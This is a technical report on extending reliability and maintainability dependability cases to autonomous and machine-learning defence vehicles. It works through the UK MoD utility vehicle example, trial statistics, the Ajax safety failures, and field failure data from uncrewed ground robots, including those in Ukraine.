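# Applying Dependability Cases to AI-Enabled and Autonomous Defence Systems

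## Dependability cases, learned components and autonomy: the basics

A dependability case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work when its users need it to. Engineers mostly write dependability cases for expensive, complex equipment built in small numbers, because a buyer cannot run a thousand copies and count the breakdowns. Much military equipment fits this description, and the UK Ministry of Defence brought dependability cases into its standards in October 1999. Armed forces now also want vehicles that steer themselves and software that learns to recognise objects from examples. There appears to be no public dependability case for a defence vehicle with such a trained component. Whether the method could cover one depends on the method's assumptions.

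### The case and its parts

The international reference is IEC 62741, *Demonstration of dependability requirements* (2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. According to IEC's catalogue, the text will stay as it is until 2027.

Dependability here means the "ability to perform as and when required". IEC (2024), a broader standard on managing dependability, defines its attributes. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure for a stated interval under stated conditions. Maintainability is the ability to stay in working order, or return to it, under given conditions of maintenance. Supportability concerns the spares, tools and trained staff needed for maintenance. Availability is being ready for use. It results from the other attributes, so a truck that breaks down every week and takes ten minutes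 to mend is about as available as one that breaks down once a year and then waits nine hours for a part.

A dependability case makes one top-level claim, that the system meets its requirements. Its writers split that claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each. If the claim is that a vehicle will finish nine missions in ten without breaking down, one sub-claim might be that the gearbox survives a desert summer, and the evidence for it might be a bench test at 50 degrees. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why results from a bench apply to a gearbox in a moving vehicle. *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, by Despotou and Kelly at the University of York, points out that a case needs both, because an argument has no foundation without evidence, and readers have to guess what test results prove if there is no argument.

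IEC accepts many sorts of evidence, including records of earlier use, calculations, trials, simulations, expert opinion and suppliers' dependability cases for their own components. Where evidence is missing, the case's writers may rely on an assumption, such as one about climate or maintenance, as long as they state it and plan how to check it.

Engineers can support a claim either by giving sufficient direct grounds for it or by arguing that they have found and treated every significant risk to it. The second approach requires evidence that the search for risks was thorough, a requirement that is easy to overlook. For a gearbox, a long record of past failures can provide this evidence, but a new kind of component has no such record.

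That list is the risk register, which records what could stop the project from succeeding, how likely and how serious each item is, and what the engineers will do about it. IEC has two kinds of risk in mind. The system may fail to meet its requirements, or it may meet them but nobody can demonstrate it, because no suitable test exists or the test would cost too much or take too long.

The number of trial missions needed to demonstrate reliability grows quickly as the required reliability rises. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a vehicle completes at least a fraction *R* of its missions, and sets a trial of *n* missions with no failures allowed. A vehicle exactly at the limit would pass with probability *R*ⁿ, so *n* must be large enough to bring *R*ⁿ down to 0.05 or less. That takes 29 missions for *R* = 0.9, 299 for 0.99 and 2,995 for 0.999. The calculation also assumes that the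 missions are independent and resemble real use, and that nobody alters the vehicle during the trial.

The UK Ministry of Defence reached the same conclusion from experience. Its guidance on reliability and maintainability (R&M), *The Case for R&M* in the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, describes acceptance trials that become longer and more expensive as the required reliability rises. These trials also come late in a project, when problems are most expensive to fix.

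The alternative is to gather evidence from the start. An evidence framework sets out what evidence the project will produce and when. Progressive assurance is the narrowing of uncertainty that should follow. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems shows this uncertainty as a band around an estimate. Early on, engineers may estimate the reliability as *x* but accept that the true value could be anywhere from *x* − *z* to *x* + *y*. Each test or analysis should narrow the band, whether or not the estimate changes. At planned points, the project compares the estimate and the width of the band with success criteria set in advance, and changes its plan if either falls short.

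The band can widen again if a redesign makes part of the evidence obsolete or new results contradict old ones. IEC regards changes in requirements and surroundings as normal over a system's life. Equipment with a good record elsewhere usually starts with less uncertainty, but its case needs careful reassessment in a new application or environment. A case therefore stays open until the equipment is retired. The UK manual's chapter *Assurance Through The R&M Case* lists the events that should prompt engineers to revisit it: a modification, a change in how or where people use the system, new requirements, or performance that departs from the design intention. A supplier that retrained a component every few months would reopen the case each time.

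Much of the analysis behind the register comes from two techniques. In failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), engineers go through a system part by part, noting each way the part can fail, what would follow and how much it matters. In a fault tree, they work backwards from one unwanted event, such as loss of steering, to the combinations of faults that could produce it. To assign realistic frequencies in either analysis, they need an operational profile, an account of how often each kind of input or condition occurs in actual use.

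### Where safety belongs

IEC 62741 does not cover safety or the environment. A separate safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. Like a dependability case, it consists of claims, argument and evidence, but it addresses a different question. A truck with a flat battery is safe but unusable, while one with failing brakes may complete every mission until it causes a fatal accident.

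Computer scientists have long defined dependability more broadly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) counts safety as an attribute of dependability, along with reliability, availability, integrity and maintainability. It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. It treats security as an overlapping property that shares availability and integrity with dependability and adds confidentiality. The dependability entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, allows for this broader usage, noting that safety and security are in some cases part of dependability or overlap with it.

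Despotou and Kelly argue that, under the wide definition, a dependability case needs more than separate branches showing that a system is safe, secure and fast, because these attributes conflict. In civil aviation, for example, availability often conflicts with safety, since an airliner grounded over a doubtful warning light is safe but unavailable. The attributes also lack a common unit, so a risk of injury cannot be subtracted from a mean time to failure. They propose a separate argument for each attribute, all set within a trade-off argument that explains how the designers settled the conflicts. They note that one established method of scoring objectives against each other produces numbers without the reasons behind them, and they judged that dependability cases still needed substantial work to match the maturity of safety cases.

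A project can keep safety in a separate document fairly easily when a vehicle has a driver, because reliability engineers look after the engine and the driver decides when to brake. Once the vehicle makes its own driving decisions, the same component matters to both the safety case and the dependability case. For example, a camera system might stop the vehicle whenever its confidence that a person is in the way exceeds a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the vehicle stops for more people but also for more bushes and shadows. Raising it lets the vehicle finish more missions, but the vehicle also hits more people. A dependability case that ignored safety could then record a higher threshold as an improvement, even though the safety case has to record it as a harm. IEC's exclusion of safety is still workable, but only if both cases use the same threshold and someone argues the trade-off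 openly, much as Despotou and Kelly suggest.

Who has to make that argument also changes. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for its safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

What counts as a failure also becomes less clear. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail by departing from its specification, or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Safety engineers speak of a functional insufficiency when a system operates as built but still fails because its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. An FMECA that looks for broken parts has no obvious place to record this. Autonomous systems are especially prone to it because, according to the Department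 of Defense, requirements for their behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

### Learned and autonomous are different properties

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. An autonomous system selects actions without a person directing each one. Either property can occur without the other, though people often conflate them. The Department of Defense distinguishes between them, and its guidebook covers both autonomous systems whose behaviour comes from machine learning and those that follow complex programmed rules.

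| | A person directs it | It selects its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules only** | A truck with a driver and a conventional engine controller | An underwater vehicle that plans a route around obstacles using rules its programmers wrote |
| **Learned component** | A thermal camera, trained on labelled images, that marks possible vehicles on a screen for an operator to check | A truck that steers itself by means of a network trained on images of roads and tracks |

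Having nobody aboard is a further matter. A remotely driven vehicle is empty, but it is not autonomous, because its driver sits somewhere else.

Autonomy and learning cause problems in different parts of a dependability case. Autonomy removes the person who might have noticed and corrected a bad decision, while learning removes the written rules that a reviewer could have read. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that, for a tester, AI consisting of human-written rules is just software, and standard software testing applies. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model arrives at a procedure that nobody wrote down. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, which generally have no plain meaning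 in terms of the problem.

The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. This makes it harder to generalise from test results. An engineer who has tested a gearbox at 50 degrees can usually say something about how it will behave at 49, but a correct detection in one photograph is much weaker evidence about the next, even if the two look alike to a person. On a risk register, the risk of being unable to demonstrate that a requirement is met is likely to grow, whatever happens to the risk of not meeting it.

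Standards for measuring the reliability of learned components are still at an early stage. The work list published by IEC's dependability committee (IEC TC 56, 2025) included work on the standards for fault trees and failure mode analysis, but no item on AI. A specification from another committee, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026), was a working draft in May 2026.

According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Learned AI stays the same until someone retrains it, so engineers can in principle write a dependability case for it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the Pentagon to identify AI and autonomous projects by the characteristics that make them hard to assure, and not by broad definitions. This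 is good advice for dependability cases, because knowing whether anyone supervises the decisions, whether anyone can read the rules and how often the design changes tells an engineer much more than knowing whether the system contains AI.

The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems illustrates the conventional method's assumptions in its worked example, a military utility vehicle. It treats a basic failure as a condition that needs unscheduled maintenance to return the vehicle to its design and build standard, discounts failures caused by human error or misuse, and assumes a full crew aboard at all times. Avižienis and colleagues use "maintenance" for every modification made in service, so that maintenance continues development. This fits poorly with the idea of repair as a return to a fixed standard. A vehicle with no crew, a trained detector and a model that its supplier keeps updating each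 conflict with a different assumption in the manual. Which of the method's assumptions depend on parts that wear or break, which on a design that stays fixed, and which on a human crew?

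## A conventional dependability case: a military utility vehicle

The vehicle in the UK manual is fictitious, but its case has enough numbers for readers to check its reasoning by hand. The Ministry of Defence called this kind of document an R&M case. Other examples in the manual deal with equipment in development and in service, so together the examples cover a case from the first requirement to the annual report on worn-out batteries.

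### Why the Ministry gave up late trials

Until the late 1990s the Ministry told contractors which reliability tasks to perform, then tested the finished equipment. It stopped partly because trials were getting longer and more expensive. Revie (2008) gives two more reasons in *Evaluation of Bayes Linear Modelling to Support Reliability Assessment During Procurement*, a doctoral thesis based on work with the Ministry's reliability staff. Almost every new system contained a lot of software, which the usual reliability techniques did not suit, and contractors doubted that the Ministry knew better than they did how to develop a reliable product.

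Under the new policy, contractors choose the tasks and the Ministry audits the evidence. The idea came from safety cases, but Revie points out that a customer can relax a reliability requirement that turns out to be unachievable, whereas the law fixes safety requirements.

The customer writes an initial dependability case explaining the requirements, the contractor develops it, and an in-service manager takes it over after delivery. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems links key stages of the evidence framework to payment milestones, so late evidence may delay the contractor's payment.

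Detailed guidance is in Defence Standard 00-42 Part 3, which the Ministry of Defence has reissued five times since 1999. A standards reseller lists the latest issue, DEFSTAN's *Reliability and Maintainability Assurance Activity Part 03* (2021), as current; the "inactive" label in some catalogues applies to old issues. An earlier issue, the Ministry's *Reliability and Maintainability Assurance Guide Part 3 R&M Case* (2011), took its principles mainly from BS 5760-18, a general-purpose British guide to dependability cases. DEFSTAN's *Reliability and Maintainability Assurance Guide* (2016) has an annex on software-intensive systems. The defence standard now exists alongside BS EN 62741, the British edition of the IEC standard.

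### What the vehicle has to do

The General Purpose Utility Vehicle carries people, stores and ammunition on operations. The customer wants four versions, of which the simplest carries one tonne.

The reliability requirements refer to a standard mission, called the duty cycle. For the 1-tonne vehicle this lasts 48 hours and covers 500 km: 250 km on metalled roads, 150 km on firm tracks and 100 km across country, with gradients of up to one in four. The vehicle carries a loaded pallet for half the distance. It winches itself up a slope once and may refuel once. The rest of the time, it waits in a hiding place with its radio on, and the crew must be able to cook in it. According to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, the customer based the duty cycles, which give the case its operational profile, on three years of recorded use in theatre.

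The customer then defines three kinds of failure and sets a requirement for each.

| Kind of failure | What counts | Required chance of completing a duty cycle without one | Mean missions between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | An incident that prevents the vehicle from safely starting or successfully completing the duty cycle | 91.63% | 11.4 |
| Legislative | A condition that would put the vehicle in breach of the Road Traffic Act 1988 | 90.5% | 10 |
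| Basic | A condition that needs unscheduled maintenance | 72% | 3 |

The mission figure combines two others. The automotive system (engine, transmission, brakes and so on) must have a 93.5% chance of completing a duty cycle, and the equipment for the vehicle's particular role must have a 98% chance. The mission needs both to work, so if they fail independently, the whole vehicle's chance is 0.935 × 0.98 = 0.9163.

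The manual's figures imply a constant failure rate, which allows this to be converted into missions between failures. If failures arrive at random, on average once every *m* missions, the chance of completing one mission is *R* = e^(−1/*m*), so *m* = −1/ln *R*. For *R* = 0.9163, that gives 11.44 missions, or 549 hours. A constant rate means that an old vehicle breaks down no more often than a new one, which simplifies the arithmetic but is doubtful for anything that wears.

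The 91.63% requirement may sound more demanding than it is. The customer wants a service life of 20 years at 24 duty cycles a year, or 480 in total. Over that life, a vehicle that exactly met its targets would have about 42 mission failures and about 160 basic failures.

A breakdown does not count as a mission failure if the crew repairs it within 30 minutes using only the tools and spares aboard. The crew may make one such unscheduled repair per duty cycle. For example, a split hose that the driver replaces at the roadside in 20 minutes counts as a basic failure but not as a mission failure. This allowance depends on having a crew to make the repair, so it would not apply to an uncrewed vehicle.

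Discounting human error matters even more. If a driver puts a sound vehicle into a ditch, the mission is over but the reliability figure does not change. This makes sense in a contract, because the supplier designs the steering and does not train the driver. It also means that 91.63% is not the probability that a mission will succeed. The contents list of the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* includes a finished chapter on human impact on R&M, but marks the one on human reliability assessment "to be written". Anyone who replaces the driver with software has to decide whether driving errors now count as failures.

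### From reliability to availability

A commander wants to know how many vehicles will be ready on a given morning. The manual starts with inherent availability, which assumes ideal support:

inherent availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

Uptime is the mean time between mission failures, 549.1 hours. Downtime is the mean repair time plus half an hour of scheduled maintenance. The requirement allows repairs at the second of three maintenance levels to average two hours, so availability is 549.1 ÷ (549.1 + 2 + 0.5), or 99.55%.

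The vehicle's figure is slightly too high because the formula counts scheduled maintenance only once per failure, or once in 11.4 duty cycles. Under the manual's assumptions, every duty cycle includes half an hour of this maintenance. Counting it every time would lower the figure to about 98.6%.

A broken vehicle also has to wait while people report and recover it, find a mechanic and obtain the spares. The manual calls this time logistic delay and adds it to the downtime when calculating operational availability. The customer had no data on logistic delay, so its analysts ran a simulation with four assumed values.

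| Assumed logistic delay | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and 2 repairs | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Level 3 repairs, which take longer | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.6% |

Going from the quicker repairs to the slower ones causes a drop of at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 when the wait increases from one hour to 24.

Putting a 24-hour delay into the formula gives about 95%, which is lower than the simulation's result. The manual does not explain the gap. The simulation may have given credit for repairs finished before the vehicle's next mission, since a vehicle that does 24 two-day missions a year is idle most of the time.

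The customer then set its availability requirement at 97.6%, the figure its own model had predicted using a delay the customer had assumed. The manual describes this figure as achievable because it is the worst of the simulated cases, but a three-day wait for spares would reduce availability further. The fleet could then miss its availability target even if the contractor met every reliability and repair target. A well-stocked depot can also keep availability high when the vehicle itself is poor.

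### Dirt in the brakes

Manufacturers build commercial vehicles of this type for roads, so the customer expects any supplier to modify an existing design heavily or assemble a new vehicle from existing components, and to do so quickly. It lists eight technical risks from off-road use, including fasteners working loose, engines idling for long periods, and "water and dirt ingress into braking systems". The manual does not discuss the brake risk further, but its general recommendations suggest how a contractor would deal with it.

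The contractor first enters the risk in the project register, along with any others its own engineers find. Another chapter of the manual, *Representing the Initial R&M Case Using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, describes how to draw a case as a tree of goals with evidence at the ends of the branches. In its example, the evidence that a project has identified its R&M risks includes reports from two risk workshops. Such reports prove that people looked for risks but are weaker evidence that they did it well.

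Next, the engineers work out the conditions the brakes will face. Half of each duty cycle is off metalled roads, which adds up to 120,000 km over the vehicle's life. Using a failure mode analysis, they might then find that grit scores the discs, water temporarily reduces friction and corrosion seizes a calliper. These effects fall under more than one row of the requirements table. A seized calliper that the crew cannot free within half an hour is a mission failure. Brakes too weak for the road are a legislative failure, and pads that need replacing early are a basic failure. The safety case must also cover the brakes.

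Possible treatments include better seals, a dust shield and a more corrosion-resistant calliper. The contractor could also add a brake inspection to the scheduled maintenance. This could improve reliability but reduce availability, because maintenance would keep the vehicle out of use for longer.

For evidence, engineers could spray the brakes with muddy water on a bench and measure stopping distances after wading trials. The manual also allows field or warranty data from other users of the same design, but the contractor would have to argue that those users drove through similar dirt. Checks on production vehicles would show whether the factory was fitting the seals as well as the prototype workshop had. Timed repairs in the field would show whether two mechanics could change a calliper within the limits. The manual advises the customer and contractor to agree early on how much weight to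 give each kind of evidence.

Every step here draws on long experience of what dirt does to brakes and how to reproduce it on a bench.

### Nineteen missions without a failure

The manual also asks for statistical confidence in the design as a whole. With no failures allowed, the earlier calculation gives the number of duty cycles for any required reliability *R* and confidence *C*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

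For *R* = 0.9163 and 80% confidence, *n* is 18.4, which rounds up to 19 duty cycles. One vehicle would have to cover 9,500 km in 38 days of continuous running. For 95% confidence, it would need 35 duty cycles and 17,500 km. Many projects could run either trial, because the requirement is modest. Proving the role equipment's 98% separately, at 80% confidence, would take 80 duty cycles.

However, good vehicles can fail a zero-failure trial. A design that was twice as reliable as required, averaging almost 23 missions between failures, would have only a 44% chance of completing 19 missions without a failure. Customers can allow some failures if the trial is longer. In another of the manual's examples, a contractor developing an electronic unit ran a prototype trial that allowed seven attributable failures, and recorded six.

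The trial would also provide little evidence about brake corrosion. Its nineteen duty cycles amount to less than ten months of normal use, and 38 days is too short to show slow corrosion or the effects of long storage, which the customer lists as a separate risk. The case therefore needs both the whole-vehicle trial and the brake tests, because they provide different evidence.

The electronic unit, which connects new command equipment to old, also shows how a contractor and customer divide the remaining risks. The customer originally asked for 100% reliability. After discussion, the two sides agreed on figures that testing could address, such as a 98% chance that the unit provides a defined level of function when required over a two-year deployment. Failure mode analysis found a single health-monitoring card that nobody could repair, so the contractor added a second in parallel. The contractor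 still listed two critical risks: software, with the comment that "software is always a problem", and the move to production.

The Ministry also kept the risks that it might use the unit differently from what both sides had agreed and that it might later introduce new missions or areas of operation. This division is reasonable for an electronic unit, since the customer decides where to send it, but it means that the contractor's claim holds only within the agreed usage. The limits of that usage matter a great deal, and are much harder to define, for a component that has learned from examples of one environment.

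### A radar in service

After delivery, records of actual use start to replace predictions. The manual's last example is an annual report on the Guardsman Mk II, a portable radar that detects intruders around a camp. One duty cycle is 24 hours of continuous, stationary operation on battery power. During the year, 26 radars completed about 994 duty cycles.

The radars had 11 mission failures, or one every 90 duty cycles, which gives a mission reliability of 98.9% against a requirement of 98.2%. But they needed unscheduled maintenance 379 times, so their basic reliability, the share of duty cycles without such maintenance, was only 68.3% against a requirement of 90.48%. Availability still exceeded its target, because staff moved equipment around and did most of the repairs when nobody needed the radar. The report calls the resulting maintenance workload unsustainable, since technicians could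 keep up only by neglecting other electronic equipment. A customer who looked only at mission reliability and availability would have missed this problem.

The individual faults were ordinary. Batteries past their useful life caused 41 incidents. Fine sand jammed an unsealed power switch. Engineers were testing a sealed replacement and had rejected a nylon cover as not worth the effort. Several covers had damaged catches with plier marks on them.

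Those catches show why the rule about human error is hard to apply, since the cause of a failure has to be known before the failure can be discounted. According to the report, users were suspected of causing many of the failures, but this could not be confirmed because incident reports did not accurately record where each radar had stood or when it had failed.

One fault came from a change in use. Four power regulation boards failed during the year, all in radars drawing power from a vehicle. Only three radars were used this way, for a total of 37 duty cycles, so a board failed about once every nine duty cycles. Radars in static use completed 957 duty cycles without a board failure, so the fleet average of four failures in 994 duty cycles greatly understates the rate in mobile use. Investigators suspected voltage spikes in the vehicles' electrical supply. The required duty cycle covers only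 static use, so this is the kind of risk that the electronics contractor left with the Ministry.

### How assessors reached a verdict

Ministry staff had to decide whether such cases were convincing. In October 2004 Revie began interviewing nine of the people involved, choosing a senior manager, a specialist and a project representative from each of the land, sea and air sections. They agreed that the evaluation was subjective. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same case showed that the requirements would be met, and the Ministry had no strict rules for settling such disagreements. Most said they had too little time. They were mainly engineers, and one specialist knew of only one colleague in the central reliability team who could handle the statistical problems.

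Timing weakened them further because, according to a graph one specialist drew, the Ministry had very little influence over reliability once the contractor had signed. The contractor was supposed to prove that the equipment met its requirements, but the Ministry often had to prove that it did not. One specialist said that if the forces needed something urgently, "as long as the item is safe, it will be accepted warts and all". Revie also found that assessors tended to rely on the newest evidence, or on the kind they valued most, instead of combining all the evidence in the case.

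The 2008 issue of the defence standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Assurance Guidance Part 3 R&M Case*, includes a checklist for judging whether evidence is adequate, which it describes as generic. An assessor can use a checklist as a reminder to look at the bench test, but still has to judge how far the bench test should outweigh a disappointing trial.

Revie's proposal for this was Bayes linear analysis. A full Bayesian model requires complete probability distributions, which take a long time to extract from experts. The Bayes linear version needs only expected values, variances (how unsure the assessor is about each quantity) and covariances (how strongly the quantities are related). Suppose an assessor expects a vehicle to average 10 missions between failures, with a standard deviation of 4. She expects a trial to produce an estimate of 10 as well,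 but with a standard deviation of 5 because trials are noisy, and she sets the covariance at 16. If the trial then produces an estimate of 14, her new expectation is

10 + (16 ÷ 25) × (14 − 10) = 12.56

and her variance falls from 16 to 16 − 16² ÷ 25 = 5.76, a standard deviation of 2.4.

The second calculation does not use the trial result, so an assessor can work out how much a planned test would reduce her uncertainty before anyone pays for it, while the Ministry still has influence. Revie applied this to a live competition between three contractors. He used the model to compare how reliable the decision maker believed each system to be and how far each contractor's programme would reduce her uncertainty. On a second project, he combined trial data with expert opinion about two systems close to entering service. He judged that the method gave both decision makers excellent support, but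 this does not show that it correctly predicted how the equipment would perform.

The method reduces the variance by the same amount whether a result is shocking or expected. This makes it useful for planning, but it is also a weakness, because a sensible engineer might be less certain after a shocking trial than before it. The method also takes the assessor's covariances as given, so if she trusts a worthless source of evidence, the calculation will give that evidence undeserved weight.

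### Ajax

Something close to this happened with Ajax, a family of six armoured vehicles that General Dynamics UK builds for the British Army, although the best-documented failure concerns the safety case rather than the R&M case. According to the Ministry of Defence's *HS&EP Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), the safety case relied on a calculator supplied by General Dynamics to estimate how long soldiers could safely ride in the vehicle at a given speed over given terrain. The calculator drew on a fairly small data set, mostly the company's own, and left out some sources of noise and vibration.

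In January 2020 the Ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, warned procurement staff that the calculator might be producing underestimates. In February the officer commanding the Army's armoured trials unit advised against starting trials and called reliance on the company's unverified data "unethical". The unit later accepted the proposed controls, under which crews could stop if they felt symptoms, and trials began in March. By mid-August eight soldiers had gone to the medical centre with possible symptoms of vibration or noise injury. In September Dstl reported an error in the calculator, which meant crews had experienced much more noise than anyone had thought. The Ministry halted almost all use in November 2020, resumed trials in February 2021 and stopped them again in June.

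By December 2021 the Ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from the vehicles. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health. Eleven had recommendations for long-term limits on noise exposure, and seven of the eleven had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. The reviewers could not establish that the vehicle had caused anyone's hearing loss.

The calculator's output was an assumption that somebody had to check, and on Ajax the check was repeatedly delayed. General Dynamics acknowledged in December 2019 that the vehicles needed instruments to measure noise and vibration, but the reviewers saw no evidence that the company ever fitted them. The company's incident reporting system, the same type that supplied the radar's figures, held 23 reports of noise or vibration from the Army's trials unit and none from the company's own crews. The trials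 unit's own spreadsheet listed 75 events involving symptoms or possible injury. The two counts cover different periods, so they do not measure under-reporting, but the problem would have looked much milder to anyone relying on the company's system.

The reviewers concluded that the warnings together justified stopping the trials, even if no single one did. Officials asked for more data instead. Revie's interviewees had described the same burden of proof, except that people now had to prove the vehicle harmful before anyone would stop using it.

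The contract made late discoveries expensive because the Ministry had agreed in 2014 to let manufacture overlap with demonstration, partly to secure savings. The factory was therefore building vehicles while the trials were still revealing their faults, which defeated the purpose of progressive assurance. The suspended trials were also the first stage of the vehicle's reliability growth programme, so the weak safety case delayed the reliability evidence too.

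In November 2025 soldiers fell ill during Exercise Titan Storm. Civil Service World's *'Angry is an understatement'* reports that 25 of the 35 people involved had returned to duty by the time a minister updated Parliament, and that two had symptoms unrelated to Ajax. A further review, the Simcock Review, was published on 30 November 2026. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), the review concluded that Ajax had been declared ready for operations too early, and blamed optimism bias, poor communication and failures in listening and assurance. It found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers.

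On the same day the Ministry added £2.2 billion to the programme, mostly for maintaining and operating the vehicles. Lynch (2026), in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, puts the total cost at £8.5 billion. Some of the new money will pay for an automatic track tensioner, if it passes its trials. The 2021 reviewers listed track tension among the sources of the noise and vibration.

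## Uncrewed military vehicles and boats: failures with no crew aboard

Some of the early evidence against Ajax came from soldiers who felt ill after riding in it. An uncrewed vehicle has no one aboard to report such symptoms or to repair it when it stops. Armies and rescue services have used remotely driven ground robots for more than two decades, so there are records of their failures.

### Six to twenty hours between failures

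*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pools ten studies of 15 models of uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) in military or urban search and rescue work. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. The other eight were field tests by a US Army evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood. The paper classifies failures by cause (physical or human), impact and repairability.

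According to Carlson's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), the robots averaged between 6 and 20 hours between failures, depending on what counts as a failure. The closest figure for the UK's utility vehicle is its requirement for basic failures, which works out at one every 146 hours. The comparison is rough because the machines did different work and the UK figure is a requirement rather than a measured result.

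The most common source of failure varied between studies. In one, half of the failures came from effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or to handle things, while in another, 54% came from the control system. Carlson and Murphy also list short wireless range, too little bandwidth for video, and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions.

Carlson found that two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies could be repaired in the field. But in a different study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired it.

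These robots are now museum pieces, but several of their problems have reappeared in Ukraine.

### Counting robots in Ukraine

*Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives a later ministry total of more than 203,000 for the year. The monthly counts come from DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield management software. According to LB.ua (2026), DELTA added an option for reporting these missions only at the end of 2025, so some of the early growth may be due to more reporting rather than more missions.

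Units also have a reason to report their successes. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a second system that verifies completed sorties and awards points, which units can exchange for equipment. The ministry does not publish the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a completion rate from its totals.

The available completion figures cover only particular units or conditions. One Ukrainian officer, cited in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions because of Russian drones and rough terrain. The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* gives what looks like the same figure for one battalion's attempts to evacuate wounded soldiers. The figure should not be applied to all 203,000 missions.

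Counts of losses disagree even more. The Oryx website, which counts only losses visible in photographs and videos, had recorded 247 Ukrainian and 69 Russian ground robots when Ukrainska Pravda published *Russia's army of robots* (2026) in May. But Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that a single brigade was losing two to five robots a day. At that rate, one brigade would lose 247 robots in seven weeks to four months, so Oryx's count is probably far too low. For Russian losses, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that figure alongside a General Staff tally of 3,213 since 2022. Some of the robots hit may have survived, but the two official figures are still hard to reconcile.

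*Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a commander's estimate that robots which once ran 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk. The commander blames small attack drones and mines. If the chance of loss is the same on every mission, a robot that lasts 12 missions on average has about a 92% chance of surviving each one, and a robot that lasts three has about a 67% chance. The 92% figure is almost the same as the utility vehicle's required mission reliability.

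Engineers normally count enemy fire under survivability, not reliability. In Ukraine the two are hard to separate, because a robot that breaks down in the open is an easy target. The record may then list a drone strike as the cause of loss, even though a loose antenna had stopped the robot first. Anyone using Ukrainian losses as evidence would need to know what each robot was doing just before the strike.

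Soldiers describe many ordinary breakdowns. In Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil*, a unit commander lists overheating electronics, weak components and wheels clogged with wet soil, often on the first mission of a robot that had performed well in trials. Internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda mention faulty running gear, bad batteries and cameras, and trouble moving in rain. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, other soldiers complain of antennas shaking loose and a safety cut-off switch that driving could trip.

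### What the crew used to do

Conventional failure analysis can handle all of these faults. A battery overheats the same way with or without a driver nearby, and engineers can trace the consequences with the usual tables and fault trees. Harris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Risk and Reliability Modelling for Multi-Vehicle Marine Domains*, count both techniques among the most widely used for predicting failures of uncrewed marine vehicles. Their method starts with a list of critical items, such as battery voltage, and gives each one a protective function. The list grows as vehicles become more autonomous and as more of them have to work together.

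Without a crew, the same faults have worse consequences. A driver can smell a hot brake or hear a worn bearing and stop before the part fails. An uncrewed vehicle needs sensors to detect the same problems, and the sensors can fail too. The utility vehicle's duty cycle also includes winching itself up a slope, which requires a person to attach the cable.

The largest effect on the figures comes from losing the crew's 30-minute repairs. Suppose that crews now rescue half of all stoppages that would otherwise end a mission. The required mission reliability of 91.63% corresponds to −ln 0.9163, or 0.0874 mission failures per duty cycle. If these are only the half that the crew could not fix, the hardware actually stops 0.1748 times per duty cycle. With nobody aboard, every stoppage ends the mission, so the chance of completing one is

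e^(−0.1748) = 0.84

The same hardware has gone from about 91.6% to about 84%, with twice as many mission failures over its life.

The manual does not give the share of stoppages that crews repair, so the figure of one half is an assumption. If crews repair only a quarter, an uncrewed version would complete 89% of its missions. The 72% requirement for basic failures, which include those repaired at the roadside, gives a lower limit. An uncrewed version that met this requirement would complete 72% of its missions even if every basic failure stopped the vehicle.

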